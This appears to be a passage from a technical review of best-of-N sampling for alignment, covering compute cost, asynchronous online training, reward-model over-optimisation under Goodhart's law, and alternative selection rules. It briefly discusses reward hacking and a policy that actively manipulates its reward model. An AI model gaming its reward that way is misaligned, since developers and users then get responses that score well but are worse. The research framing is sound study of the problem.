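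A large N still takes a lot of compute with this kind of pruning, because every response must be generated up to the first checkpoint. In the example with 500-token responses, the same rule at N = 200 would generate as many tokens as 88 complete responses.

The same predictor can be used to set how many responses to start. In adaptive sampling, the model writes one response and stops if it predicts that another attempt is unlikely to be better. Otherwise it increases the total to two, four, eight and finally 16. On GSM8K, one random sample was correct 84.2% of the time and the best of 16 was correct 91.0%. Adaptive sampling reached 89.2% with an average of 1.2 samples, or 74% of the gain, and 90.8% with 3.7 samples. Part of the gain at 1.2 samples probably comes from temperature, because the method draws its first response at temperature zero, which often suits maths, and at that average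 it usually stopped after one response.

Both teams measured the quality of the selected answers, but neither trained a model on them. When the goal is to build max-min pairs rather than answer users, early stopping leaves no suitable rejected response, because the dropped responses are incomplete and the survivors all score fairly well. A developer could let five random responses finish and reject the worst of them, a rule that Xiao and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

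Early scores may also add bias, because developers usually train reward models on complete responses. In the Moon example, the program might drop response D because it opens by expressing doubt, before the correct explanation begins.

Adaptive sampling is easier to apply to training data. In Manvi and colleagues' data, about 40% of the pairs were effectively ties, with scores no more than 0.01 apart. More samples may not help on prompts where the model always gives much the same answer, so a developer could skip them.

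On maths problems, a program can simply continue until it has one correct and one incorrect solution. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, this takes on average

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

samples. That is three samples at a success rate of 50% and about 20 at 95%. Pang and colleagues always drew 30. A developer would still want an upper limit, because the average grows without bound as p approaches 0 or 1.

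### Generating and training at the same time

In ordinary online training, generation and training alternate, so each leaves some hardware idle. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained with online DPO and ran the two steps in parallel. One GPU generated the next batch of responses while the others trained on the previous batch, so every update used responses from a policy one step out of date.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs, running in parallel cut training time by 38%, and both versions won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written responses. On GSM8K, the parallel version trained a 1-billion-parameter model in 129 minutes instead of 218 and reached 52.6% accuracy, compared with 52.2%. Software differences may explain part of the GSM8K result, because only the parallel version used vLLM in the team's other four-GPU experiments.

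The parallel setup also left time for extra samples. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, training took longer than generation, so the GPU generating summaries was idle half the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used that time to sample four summaries per prompt instead of two, and trained on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. The gap between the two scores roughly doubled, close to the 1.8-fold increase expected for normally distributed scores.

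They then halved both the learning rate and the number of updates. The policy reached the same win rate, judged by a separate gold reward model, in just over half the time, but it drifted further from its starting point. This was 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training.

Under the cost model, going from two samples to four raises the compute per prompt by a third, from 24LP to 32LP. If four samples also halve the number of updates, total compute falls by a third. To match the total compute of N = 2, N = 8 would have to halve the number of updates, and N = 200 would have to cut it by a factor of 34.

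If generation is the slow step instead, the training GPUs are idle part of the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used this time to make two or three updates on each batch. Their two smaller models then reached a higher win rate for the same number of samples, but again with more drift.

How old the responses can be depends on the training method. *DORA* (2026) describes an asynchronous reinforcement learning system that limits how many versions a response may lag behind the current policy. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training when the generating GPUs received a new copy of the policy every one to four updates. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that online DPO was the most robust to older data of the losses they compared, and that larger policies were more robust than smaller ones.

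In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues tested a much longer delay on maths problems. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's average. They sampled once every 64 updates instead of before every update, drawing 64 times as many responses each time. This removes most of the waiting but requires the same number of samples. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary GRPO did significantly worse on this schedule.

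Liu and colleagues removed the deficit by updating the reference model regularly during training and limiting how much a large change in any one token's probability could affect the loss. The model then scored 59.3% on MATH500, the same as with sampling at every update. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) similarly reports that a method reusing earlier samples can match or beat GRPO on competition maths and coding.

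For general requests, Liu and colleagues trained on an existing dataset without sampling new responses. Online GRPO took more than 12 times as long. With the two changes, training on the existing dataset matched the online results and was over six times faster. The comparison doesn't include producing that dataset, and the method worked much less well on responses improbable under the starting model.

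These experiments all measured trained models, so they apply to training more directly than the work on early stopping does. Only the four-sample experiment selected the best and worst responses from more than two. None of the experiments used models with more than 27 billion parameters.

### Paying once or paying for every answer

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* points out that answering users with best-of-N reduces the rate at which a model can produce answers by a factor of N. A developer who instead trains on the selected responses generates the extra samples only once.

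Answering a question takes 4NLP operations with best-of-N and 2LP with the trained policy. In the example with 60,000 prompts, training saves more compute than it uses after roughly 120,000 questions at N = 5 and roughly 61,000 at N = 200. A popular chat product would pass either figure quickly. For a model that answers a few thousand questions, best-of-N at answer time takes less compute, and the developer can change N or replace the reward model without retraining.

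The calculation assumes that the trained policy answers as well as best-of-N does, but Gui and colleagues' trained model fell slightly short of the theoretical win rate for best-of-8.

Fine-tuning on the winners or training on max-min pairs still requires N samples per prompt during training. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* instead uses the formula for the best-of-N distribution, π_N, and trains the policy to minimise KL(π ‖ π_N). Best-of-N is the optimal policy for a KL-penalised reward of log u, where u is the reward quantile, so training only requires estimating u for the policy's own responses, not finding the best of N. In tests on summarisation and controlled text generation, the resulting policy came closer to best-of-N than the other trained policies did.

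*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) estimates u by sampling a few base responses and counting how many score no higher. Errors in this estimate matter more as N grows, because the formula raises u to the power N − 1. At N = 64, the boost is 13 times as large for a response with u = 0.99 as for one with u = 0.95, yet 16 base responses are too few to distinguish them reliably.

Sessa and colleagues avoid drawing many responses per prompt by repeatedly training the policy to imitate best-of-2. Taking the best of two responses from a policy that already matches best-of-2 is the same as best-of-4, so ten perfect repetitions would give best-of-1,024. Their practical version, J-BOND, draws three responses per prompt at each update, one from the policy and two from a copy that slowly follows it. The policy learns to reproduce the better of the copy's two responses, and the loss penalises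 the policy's own response if it scores below both of them.

On Google's Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, at any of four penalty strengths. Direct comparisons of the responses also favoured J-BOND. J-BOND draws three samples per update, but its total compute may still be large because it needs many updates to build up the effect of a large N. Sessa and colleagues kept the number of samples low because they consider token-by-token sampling the main bottleneck of online training.

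### More prompts or more samples per prompt

A budget of 300,000 responses allows five responses for each of 60,000 prompts or 200 for each of 1,500. The second option gives much wider score gaps, but the policy learns from only 1,500 pairs.

A theoretical result favours more prompts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study how accurately a sample of n prompts with K responses each measures a policy's average reward minus its KL penalty. Their bound on the sampling error is proportional to

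1/√n + 1/√(nK)

If the total number of responses nK is fixed, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as n grows, so one response per prompt is best. More responses to the same prompts cannot make up for kinds of request those prompts don't cover.

The answer changes if processing a new prompt takes a lot of compute. Tang and colleagues find that the best number of responses per prompt, K, is then the ratio of the compute for processing the prompt to the compute for generating one response, raised to the power 2/3, with a minimum of one. If the prompt takes eight times as much compute as a response, K is four. The rule does not apply directly to preference data, because it concerns the accuracy of an average and a preference pair needs at least two responses.

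In reinforcement learning, however, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the best number of samples per problem rose with compute and then levelled off. For *IsoCompute Playbook*, they used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train three models on problems whose answers are either right or wrong, varying the number of problems per update, samples per problem and updates.

Performance levelled off at about 512 samples per problem on problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time. On problems that the model solved at most 6% of the time, it levelled off at fewer samples, because many of the extra samples went to problems that the model never solved. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best number of samples per problem fell from 512 to 256, and sampling more led to overfitting.

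Cheng and colleagues argue that more samples help partly by reducing interference between problems, where an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another. Progress was more even across problems when they drew more samples for each. On the easier set, varying the number of problems in each update changed the final result by only 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of samples per problem.

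These numbers are not a guide to choosing N for max-min pairing, because GRPO can use all 512 responses in the update, whereas max-min pairing trains on two and discards the rest. Cheng and colleagues also trained on the same problems many times. They advise using more problems per update when a developer can make only one pass through the data, which is closer to many of the DPO recipes described earlier.

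The sampling budget can be split unevenly across prompts. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a scheme that gives more samples to the prompts from which the policy is expected to learn most, while capping the number per prompt and keeping the total unchanged.

For preference pairs, the closest comparison is an experiment by Noukhovitch and colleagues that doubled the samples per prompt from two to four and halved the number of updates. The total number of responses stayed the same, so the experiment in effect used half as many prompts. The win rate did not change, but the model drifted more. The experiment did not go beyond four samples. Xiao and colleagues tested much larger values of N, but they also generated more responses in total as N increased, so their results do not show whether the extra responses would have been more useful on new prompts.

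## How true quality changes as N grows

Best-of-N selection favours responses that the reward model overrates as well as good ones, so whether the selected response improves as N grows depends on the reward model's errors. In many experiments, true quality rises with N, levels off and eventually falls. Researchers have mostly measured this by judging the selected response at inference time, without training a policy on it. The results also apply to the chosen response in a preference pair, but not directly to a policy trained on such pairs.

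### Why the winner's score overstates its quality

Suppose the true quality of a model's responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, also with a standard deviation of 1. A response can score highly because it is good, because its error is large and positive, or for both reasons.

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of five is on average 1.64 above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of this lead, and the selected response is only 0.82 better than average. With a perfect scorer, it would be 1.16 better. With N = 64, the highest score is on average 3.31 above the mean, and the selected response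 is 1.66 better than average.

In general, if the average quality and average error are both zero, the expected quality of a response with score s is

s · (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and conclude that a larger N must raise the winner's expected quality. A larger N raises the winner's score, and because the fraction is always positive, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Even if the errors have nine times the variance of quality, expected quality rises by a tenth of any gain in score. Normally distributed errors that are unrelated to quality can therefore remove most of the benefit of selection, but they can't make expected quality fall as N grows.

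### What makes quality fall

Occasional huge errors in the reward model can make true quality fall as N grows. Suppose the reward model is exactly right except for one response in a thousand, picked regardless of quality, which gets an undeserved 20 points. Such a response almost never appears among five samples, but at least one appears among 1,000 samples 63% of the time, and one is then always selected. The selected response's average quality rises to about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean near N = 130, then drops to 1.4 at N = 1,000 and 0.9 at N = 3,000.

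If the reward model's errors are unrelated to quality, best-of-N cannot do worse on average than a single sample. The winner scores at least as high as the sample with the largest error, and its own error is no larger, so its quality must be at least as high. The sample with the largest error is, on average, as good as a random sample, because errors are unrelated to quality. If best-of-N does worse on average than one random sample, the reward model must be overrating bad responses in particular.

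Gao and colleagues classify such failures using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, which is based on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. "Regressional" Goodhart is the effect of random error, as in the example with normal errors. "Extremal" Goodhart occurs when selection reaches responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

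In "causal" Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality without causing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but length does not make an answer informative. In "adversarial" Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that can. They attributed the fall in quality in their experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart.

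### A law fitted to best-of-N

Measuring a fall in quality with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. A proxy then selected the response it scored highest out of N from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, and the gold model scored that response.

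On average, the gold score rose and then fell. It fitted the formula

R = d · (a − b·d)

where R is the gain in gold score over a single sample, measured in standard deviations, and d is the square root of the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base policy. The coefficient a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how quickly the gains erode. If b were zero, the gain would grow with the square root of the KL divergence, like the upper limit that Mroueh derived. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

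Quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which is an N of about 1,400. Doubling b to 0.4 halves the maximum gain and moves the peak to about N = 12. The table shows the gain for both values of b. The coefficients are illustrative, not taken from the experiment.

| N | KL (nats) | Gain with b = 0.2 | Gain with b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
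| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| 400 | 4.99 | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

The best N therefore depends heavily on the quality of the reward model. With the better model, overshooting to 60,000 samples still gives 93% of the highest gain, while with the worse one, raising N from 8 to 400 loses most of the improvement.

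The smooth curve appears only after averaging over many prompts. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, it picked "A sponge". From N = 100 to N = 1,000, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With N = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored above the sponge.

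The main weakness of the design is that the gold model also makes mistakes, as the pothole answer shows. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The proxies and the gold model also share an architecture and may share errors, which would hide some over-optimisation.

### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks in true quality, and both coefficients changed smoothly with size. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped a lot.

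The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its responses were better to begin with. But both policies reached peak quality at almost the same KL divergence and had similar gaps between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that developers can keep roughly the same N when they switch to a larger policy, although Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes.

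They also optimised the policy against the same proxies with reinforcement learning, which followed a different curve:

R = d · (a − b·log d)

With reinforcement learning, quality rose and fell much more slowly per nat of KL divergence than with best-of-N. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and reached a higher gold score at its peak. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

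### How much selection the comparison data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence from the base policy, the best attainable gain grows roughly like

√( min( log M, K ) )

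The theory treats all responses as one large collection with normally distributed quality. For each prompt, a random share p of them is relevant. The proof combines two bounds, one of which is Mroueh's bound of σ·√(2K) on the gain in expected quality for a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference policy. Here σ is the standard deviation of quality.

The amount of preference data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about the rest, so the expected quality of the rest is average. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even a perfect reward model could do no better than pick the best of those, which gives an expected gain of at most σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

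Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses takes about M comparisons and gives their complete ranking. The developer then chooses among √(2M) responses instead of 2M, which roughly halves the logarithm and lowers the gain by a factor of about √2. The result has the same form when labels are noisy, because with enough comparisons, ranking responses by the share of their comparisons they win is still nearly correct.

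The theory suggests setting K near log(pM). Since K is about log N − 1, that puts N at about 2.7pM. With M = 60,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, N would be about 160. Ten times as many comparisons would support an N ten times as large, but the attainable gain would rise by only about 25%. Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so the rule can't give a starting value for N, but it does indicate how N should grow with the data.

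The theory also predicts that true quality levels off as N grows, rather than falling. It assumes that the reward model's score equals the expected quality given the comparisons, in which case increasing N cannot reduce expected quality. Real reward models lack this property, so exceeding the recommended N can do more harm than the theory predicts.

Aouad and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any N.

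For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These fits clearly rule out fast growth but barely separate the two logarithmic forms, although √(log M) fitted the larger proxies better. The results were similar when a third of the labels were flipped at random and when exponential reweighting of the responses replaced best-of-N.

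Every training prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit of more data may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts. The fits describe the height of the peak but not the N at which it occurs, so the advice on choosing N is based mainly on the theory.

### What human judges preferred

In a few experiments, people have judged best-of-N outputs directly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested selection from up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post, written by a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The summaries were selected using three learned reward models and ROUGE, a formula that counts words shared with a reference summary. As N grew, human ratings peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and then fell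 much faster.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also tested reinforcement learning against an early reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until higher reward-model scores went with lower human ratings. At equal average reward-model scores, people rated summaries from best-of-N and reinforcement learning about the same, even though reinforcement learning had moved further from the base policy.

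Many Reddit posts ask for advice, but posts in one forum, where people share embarrassing stories, generally do not. When Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of those posts, their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model wrongly preferred the altered version about 66% of the time, compared with about 26% for their 6.7-billion-parameter model. As N grows, the policy has more chances to write such a phrase, so the smaller model would select it more often.

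In the browsing experiments of *WebGPT*, people usually preferred the best of 64 answers to a single one. To check the selected answers, the team scored them with a second reward model trained on separate data. This model predicted human preferences well up to N = 64, but the team expected it to overestimate how much people would prefer the selected answers at larger N. The team also used it to find how to divide compute most efficiently between model size and number of samples. The efficient combinations included 4 samples from a 760-million-parameter model, 16 from a 13-billion-parameter model and 64 from a 175-billion-parameter model.

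### Measuring every N from one pool

A pool of 64 responses already contains many groups of 4 and 16, so testing N = 4, 16 and 64 separately would waste samples. An estimator from *WebGPT* averages over all these groups without listing them. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. also used it.

Suppose that the pool contains m responses to one prompt, sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and that qᵢ is the true quality of response i. Response i wins in a group of N if the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimate is

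quality of best-of-N ≈ sum over i from N to m of [ C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(m, N) ] · qᵢ

In the Moon example, responses A, B and D are correct, so a single random response is correct 60% of the time. Of the ten possible groups of two, A wins four, B three, C two and D one, so the selected answer is correct in 80% of cases. This rises to 90% with groups of three and 100% with groups of four or five.

The estimate is correct on average for every N up to m. It is noisiest near N = m, where each prompt has only one group of responses or a few nearly identical ones. A developer therefore needs somewhat more responses per prompt than the largest N being studied, and a trusted quality measurement for every response.

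The same counting works for max-min pairs. Response i is the highest and response j the lowest in C(i − j − 1, N − 2) groups, because the other members must all rank between them. The share of correctly labelled pairs at each N is the share of groups in which i is truly better than j. In the Moon example, one of the ten possible pairs at N = 2 is mislabelled, with the confident but wrong answer C marked as better than the hesitant but correct answer D. At N = 3, no group produces that pair.

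### Choosing N from measured accuracy

The October 2026 study *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* applied best-of-N to GSM8K with three answering models and two small reward models. One reward model came from OpenAssistant, an open dataset project, and the other from the more recent Skywork series. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each combination when N rises from 1 to 256.

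| Answering model | OpenAssistant reward model | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With the OpenAssistant reward model, accuracy peaked and then fell as N grew. For Qwen3.5-4B, the strongest of the three models sampled, the best N was 1. At N = 256 its accuracy was below that of a single sample, so the reward model must have favoured wrong answers rather than made random errors. With the Skywork reward model, N = 256 improved the accuracy of all three.

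The winner's score rises with N whether or not true quality improves, so a developer needs some measurements of true quality. The study's method needs only one response per prompt with a known outcome, plus a pool of other responses that have only scores. The pool provides an estimate of the known response's reward quantile u. Weighting each known outcome by N · u^(N−1), the factor by which best-of-N changes a response's probability, then gives an estimate of accuracy for every N.

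At large N, almost all the weight falls on a few prompts whose known response ranks near the top. At N = 256, the estimate from 3,973 prompts was about as noisy as one from 25 equally weighted prompts. To reduce the noise, the method predicts the accuracy of the selected responses from their scores, then uses the weighted outcomes to correct the prediction.

For Qwen3.5-4B with the OpenAssistant model, picking the N with the highest estimate still led to a harmful choice in 73% of 100 repetitions with different known responses, and lost 0.82 points on average. A more cautious rule, Safe Improvement, calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain at each N and picks the N with the highest bound, or stays at N = 1 if no bound is above zero. It made a harmful choice 14% of the time and lost 0.19 points on average.

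Caution also reduces the gain when the reward model is good. With the Skywork model, Gemma-2-2B gained 20.6 points under Safe Improvement and 22.9 under the rule that picks the highest estimate. Developers who can check every answer automatically do not need this method, because the subset estimator gives them the whole curve directly.

### Where common recipes fall on these curves

Most of the recipes described earlier use few samples. LLM-jp-4 took 4 per prompt, *Humanline* 8 and West-of-N 64, which puts their chosen responses between 0.6 and 3.2 nats from the base policy. With a good reward model, true quality is still rising in this range, and the main drawback of a small N is a smaller gain. In the example with b = 0.2, 4 samples give 54% of the highest gain and 64 give 92%. With b = 0.4, true quality peaks before N = 64.

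Even a small N can lower accuracy. In the GSM8K study, a rule based on uncorrected predictions typically chose N = 4 for Qwen3.5-4B with the OpenAssistant model and lowered its accuracy by 0.28 points. Pang and colleagues used 30 samples, but their case is different because a program checked the answers, without a learned reward model.

Xiao and colleagues tested the largest values of N, 200 and 400. They found a decline with max-min pairs that looks like over-optimisation, but it disappeared when they made only the rejected response less extreme. The chosen responses therefore cannot explain most of the decline, and plotting only their quality against N would not have revealed it.

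Wrong labels at large N probably come from systematic errors, such as a reward model that ranks confident mistakes above hesitant correct answers, rather than from ordinary noise in the scores. In the example where quality and random error vary equally, a max-min pair with the average score gap has the correct label about 95% of the time at N = 5 and more than 99.9% at N = 64.

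## Selection rules that allow for errors in the reward model

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring response even when most of its lead over the others comes from reward model error. Researchers have proposed other rules that rely less on the top score or check it against other information. Two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions about whether best-of-N needs replacing, and the answer depends partly on what the developer wants to maximise. Unless stated otherwise, the results below concern responses that are selected for users and not used for training.

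### When the goal is a high average reward

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that every response has a true reward and that the developer wants the average true reward to be as high as possible. They also assume that the reward model has a small mean squared error on the base policy's responses:

ε² = average of (score − true reward)² over responses sampled from π₀

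A small ε² still allows large errors on rare responses, which contribute little to the average.

The harm these errors can do depends on coverage, which describes how readily the base policy writes the responses that a better policy would write. If π_g is the better policy, the coverage coefficient is

C = average of π_g(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over responses y sampled from π_g

Suppose a quarter of the base policy's answers are correct, and π_g produces only those answers, in the same relative proportions. Each correct answer is then four times as likely under π_g as under the base policy, so C is 4, where a larger C means worse coverage.

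Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee an average reward within less than about √(C · ε²) of π_g, however many samples it draws. For best-of-N, with rewards between 0 and 1 and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

C/N + √(N · ε²)

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger group is more likely to contain a good response, while the second term grows because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely. The average squared error on the selected responses can therefore be up to N times as large as on ordinary ones.

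With the best choice of N, the two terms balance and the shortfall is about (C · ε²)^(1/3). If C · ε² is 0.001, this is 0.1, whereas the theoretical limit is about 0.03. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N falls this far short, so a better proof could not close the gap. The gap nearly disappears if π_g never makes any response much more than C times as likely as the base policy does. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition, because π_g can raise the probability of every correct answer by the same factor.

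Their alternative rule gives each response a weight that rises in a straight line with its score:

weight = max( 0, (r − λ) / β )

The developer chooses β, and the program sets the cut-off λ so that the average weight of the N samples is 1. It then goes through the samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. A larger β spreads the weight over more responses.

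This rule approximates the policy that maximises average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. Chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. A given β limits how much more likely any response can become, even with unlimited samples. Huang and colleagues prove that the rule reaches the theoretical limit when β is well chosen, and that its guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

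Tests of the chi-squared rule used Phi-3-Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, on maths and science questions, with up to 8,192 samples. With ArmoRM as the reward model, the rule raised accuracy on MATH by 26.7% over the base policy, compared with 21.7% for best-of-N. On GSM8K, best-of-N had a slightly larger improvement, 13.1% against 12.4%. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered GSM8K accuracy, while the chi-squared rule left it roughly unchanged.

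Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the chi-squared rule, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for it but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better in these experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed.

### When the goal is a high win rate

Sriraman and Block argue that average reward is often the wrong target, because scores learned from comparisons have no meaningful scale. They therefore aim for a high win rate against the base policy and measure the reward model's error as ε_pw, the share of pairs of responses from that policy that the model ranks wrongly.

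Leaving out constants and logarithms again, they prove that best-of-N falls short of π_g's win rate by at most

N · ε_pw + (the part of π_g's probability that exceeds N times the base policy's)

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first term keeps growing, so too many samples can still lower the win rate. There is also a proof that no selection method can guarantee a much better result than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

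One proposed rule separates the strength of selection from the number of samples. The developer chooses a number M, draws N samples, and returns a random response from the N/M with the highest reward-model scores. With M = 10 and N = 200, the response is chosen at random from the top 20. Drawing more samples locates the top tenth more precisely without making the selection stricter. The error term becomes M · ε_pw, which does not depend on N.

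With a perfect scorer and unlimited samples, the win rate is 1 − 1/(2M), or 95% for M = 10. Choosing from the top 10 of 100 samples already gives 94.6%, so drawing many more adds little. M needs tuning, just as N does. Sriraman and Block ran no experiments, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when developers do not need a guarantee that holds at large N.

### Why both results can hold

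The two papers differ in their goals and in their assumptions about the reward model. Suppose one base response in a thousand is worth 100 points and all the others are worth at most 1. A method that misses the exceptional response and returns the best ordinary one loses 99 points of average reward, but less than 0.1 percentage points of win rate. As Sriraman and Block explain, earlier proofs that best-of-N is suboptimal rely on rare, highly valuable responses like this one.

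The two measures of error can also diverge. In the earlier example of occasional huge errors, one response in a thousand received an extra 20 points regardless of its quality. The mean squared error is 0.4, and the reward model misranks about 0.1% of pairs. If the bonus were 200 points, the mean squared error would be 100 times as large, but the share of misranked pairs and the responses chosen by best-of-N would stay the same.

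When many responses are almost equally good, a reward model with a very small squared error can still misrank many pairs. This lowers the win rate but hardly affects average reward. If every answer is simply right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent goals, and both papers find that best-of-N is near-optimal with a suitable N.

Max-min pairing uses only the order of the scores, so the share of misranked pairs, ε_pw, is the more relevant measure for preference data. A group of N samples contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the probability that the max-min pair is mislabelled is at most this number times ε_pw. If ε_pw is 0.1%, the bound is 1% for N = 5 but exceeds 100% for N = 64, so it is uninformative there. Actual error rates are usually much lower, because reward models tend to misrank close pairs more often than distant ones.

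### Soft selection

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the automatic choice of the top scorer with a weighted draw. After scoring N samples, the program returns response i with probability

exp( rᵢ / β ) / ( sum over all N samples of exp( rⱼ / β ) )

A very small β gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large β gives a random sample. As N grows, the distribution of the returned response approaches the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective with the same β. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N. With 64 samples and β = 0.5, this bound is about 0.02 nats. With β = 0.1, it is far too high to be useful, so strong selection needs many more samples to approximate the optimal policy well.

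Approaching that policy does not remove the reward model's errors, because the policy is optimal only for the reward model's scores. Exponential weighting also strongly favours responses that the model greatly overrates. Huang and colleagues note that in some cases no choice of β lets KL regularisation reach the theoretical limit on average reward, so they use chi-squared divergence instead.

Soft selection can still help when the reward model is poor. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found this in theory and experiments. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit in an artificial test with 60,000 responses to one prompt. The test set the proxy score equal to the true score for most responses but reversed the relationship for the 5% with the highest proxy scores. With about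 50 or more samples, soft selection with the best β gave an average true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N, but finding that β required the true scores.

### Tuned and random N

A few true scores can also help a developer choose N. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method called HedgeTune, which needs a set of responses with both proxy scores and trusted scores, for example from a stronger but more expensive judge. The program converts each proxy score into a reward quantile u, then looks for the N at which a further increase would no longer change average true quality. If q(u) is the true quality at quantile u, this happens when

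∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The middle factor is positive when u is above e^(−1/N), which is about 0.905 at N = 10, and negative below it. Increasing N from 10 therefore shifts weight to roughly the top tenth of responses, which helps only if they are better than the rest. The same method can set β for soft selection.

The search relies on a theorem that average true quality has at most one turning point as N grows, but the theorem seems to need a further condition on how quality varies with score. For example, suppose responses are correct only if their score quantile is between 0.5 and 0.99 or above 0.9999. Accuracy then rises from 49% with one sample to 90% at N = 10, falls to about 10% at N = 1,000, and rises again to almost 100% at N = 100,000. A developer can avoid stopping at the wrong turning point by estimating quality over the whole range of N that the budget allows.

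Khalaf and colleagues also tested a random number of samples. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and takes the best of that many responses. The average number of samples, μ + 1, need not be a whole number. If reward quantiles are evenly spread, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the base policy is within 0.007 nats of the minimum for the same average quantile. This improves only slightly on a fixed N, because ordinary best-of-N is already close to that minimum.

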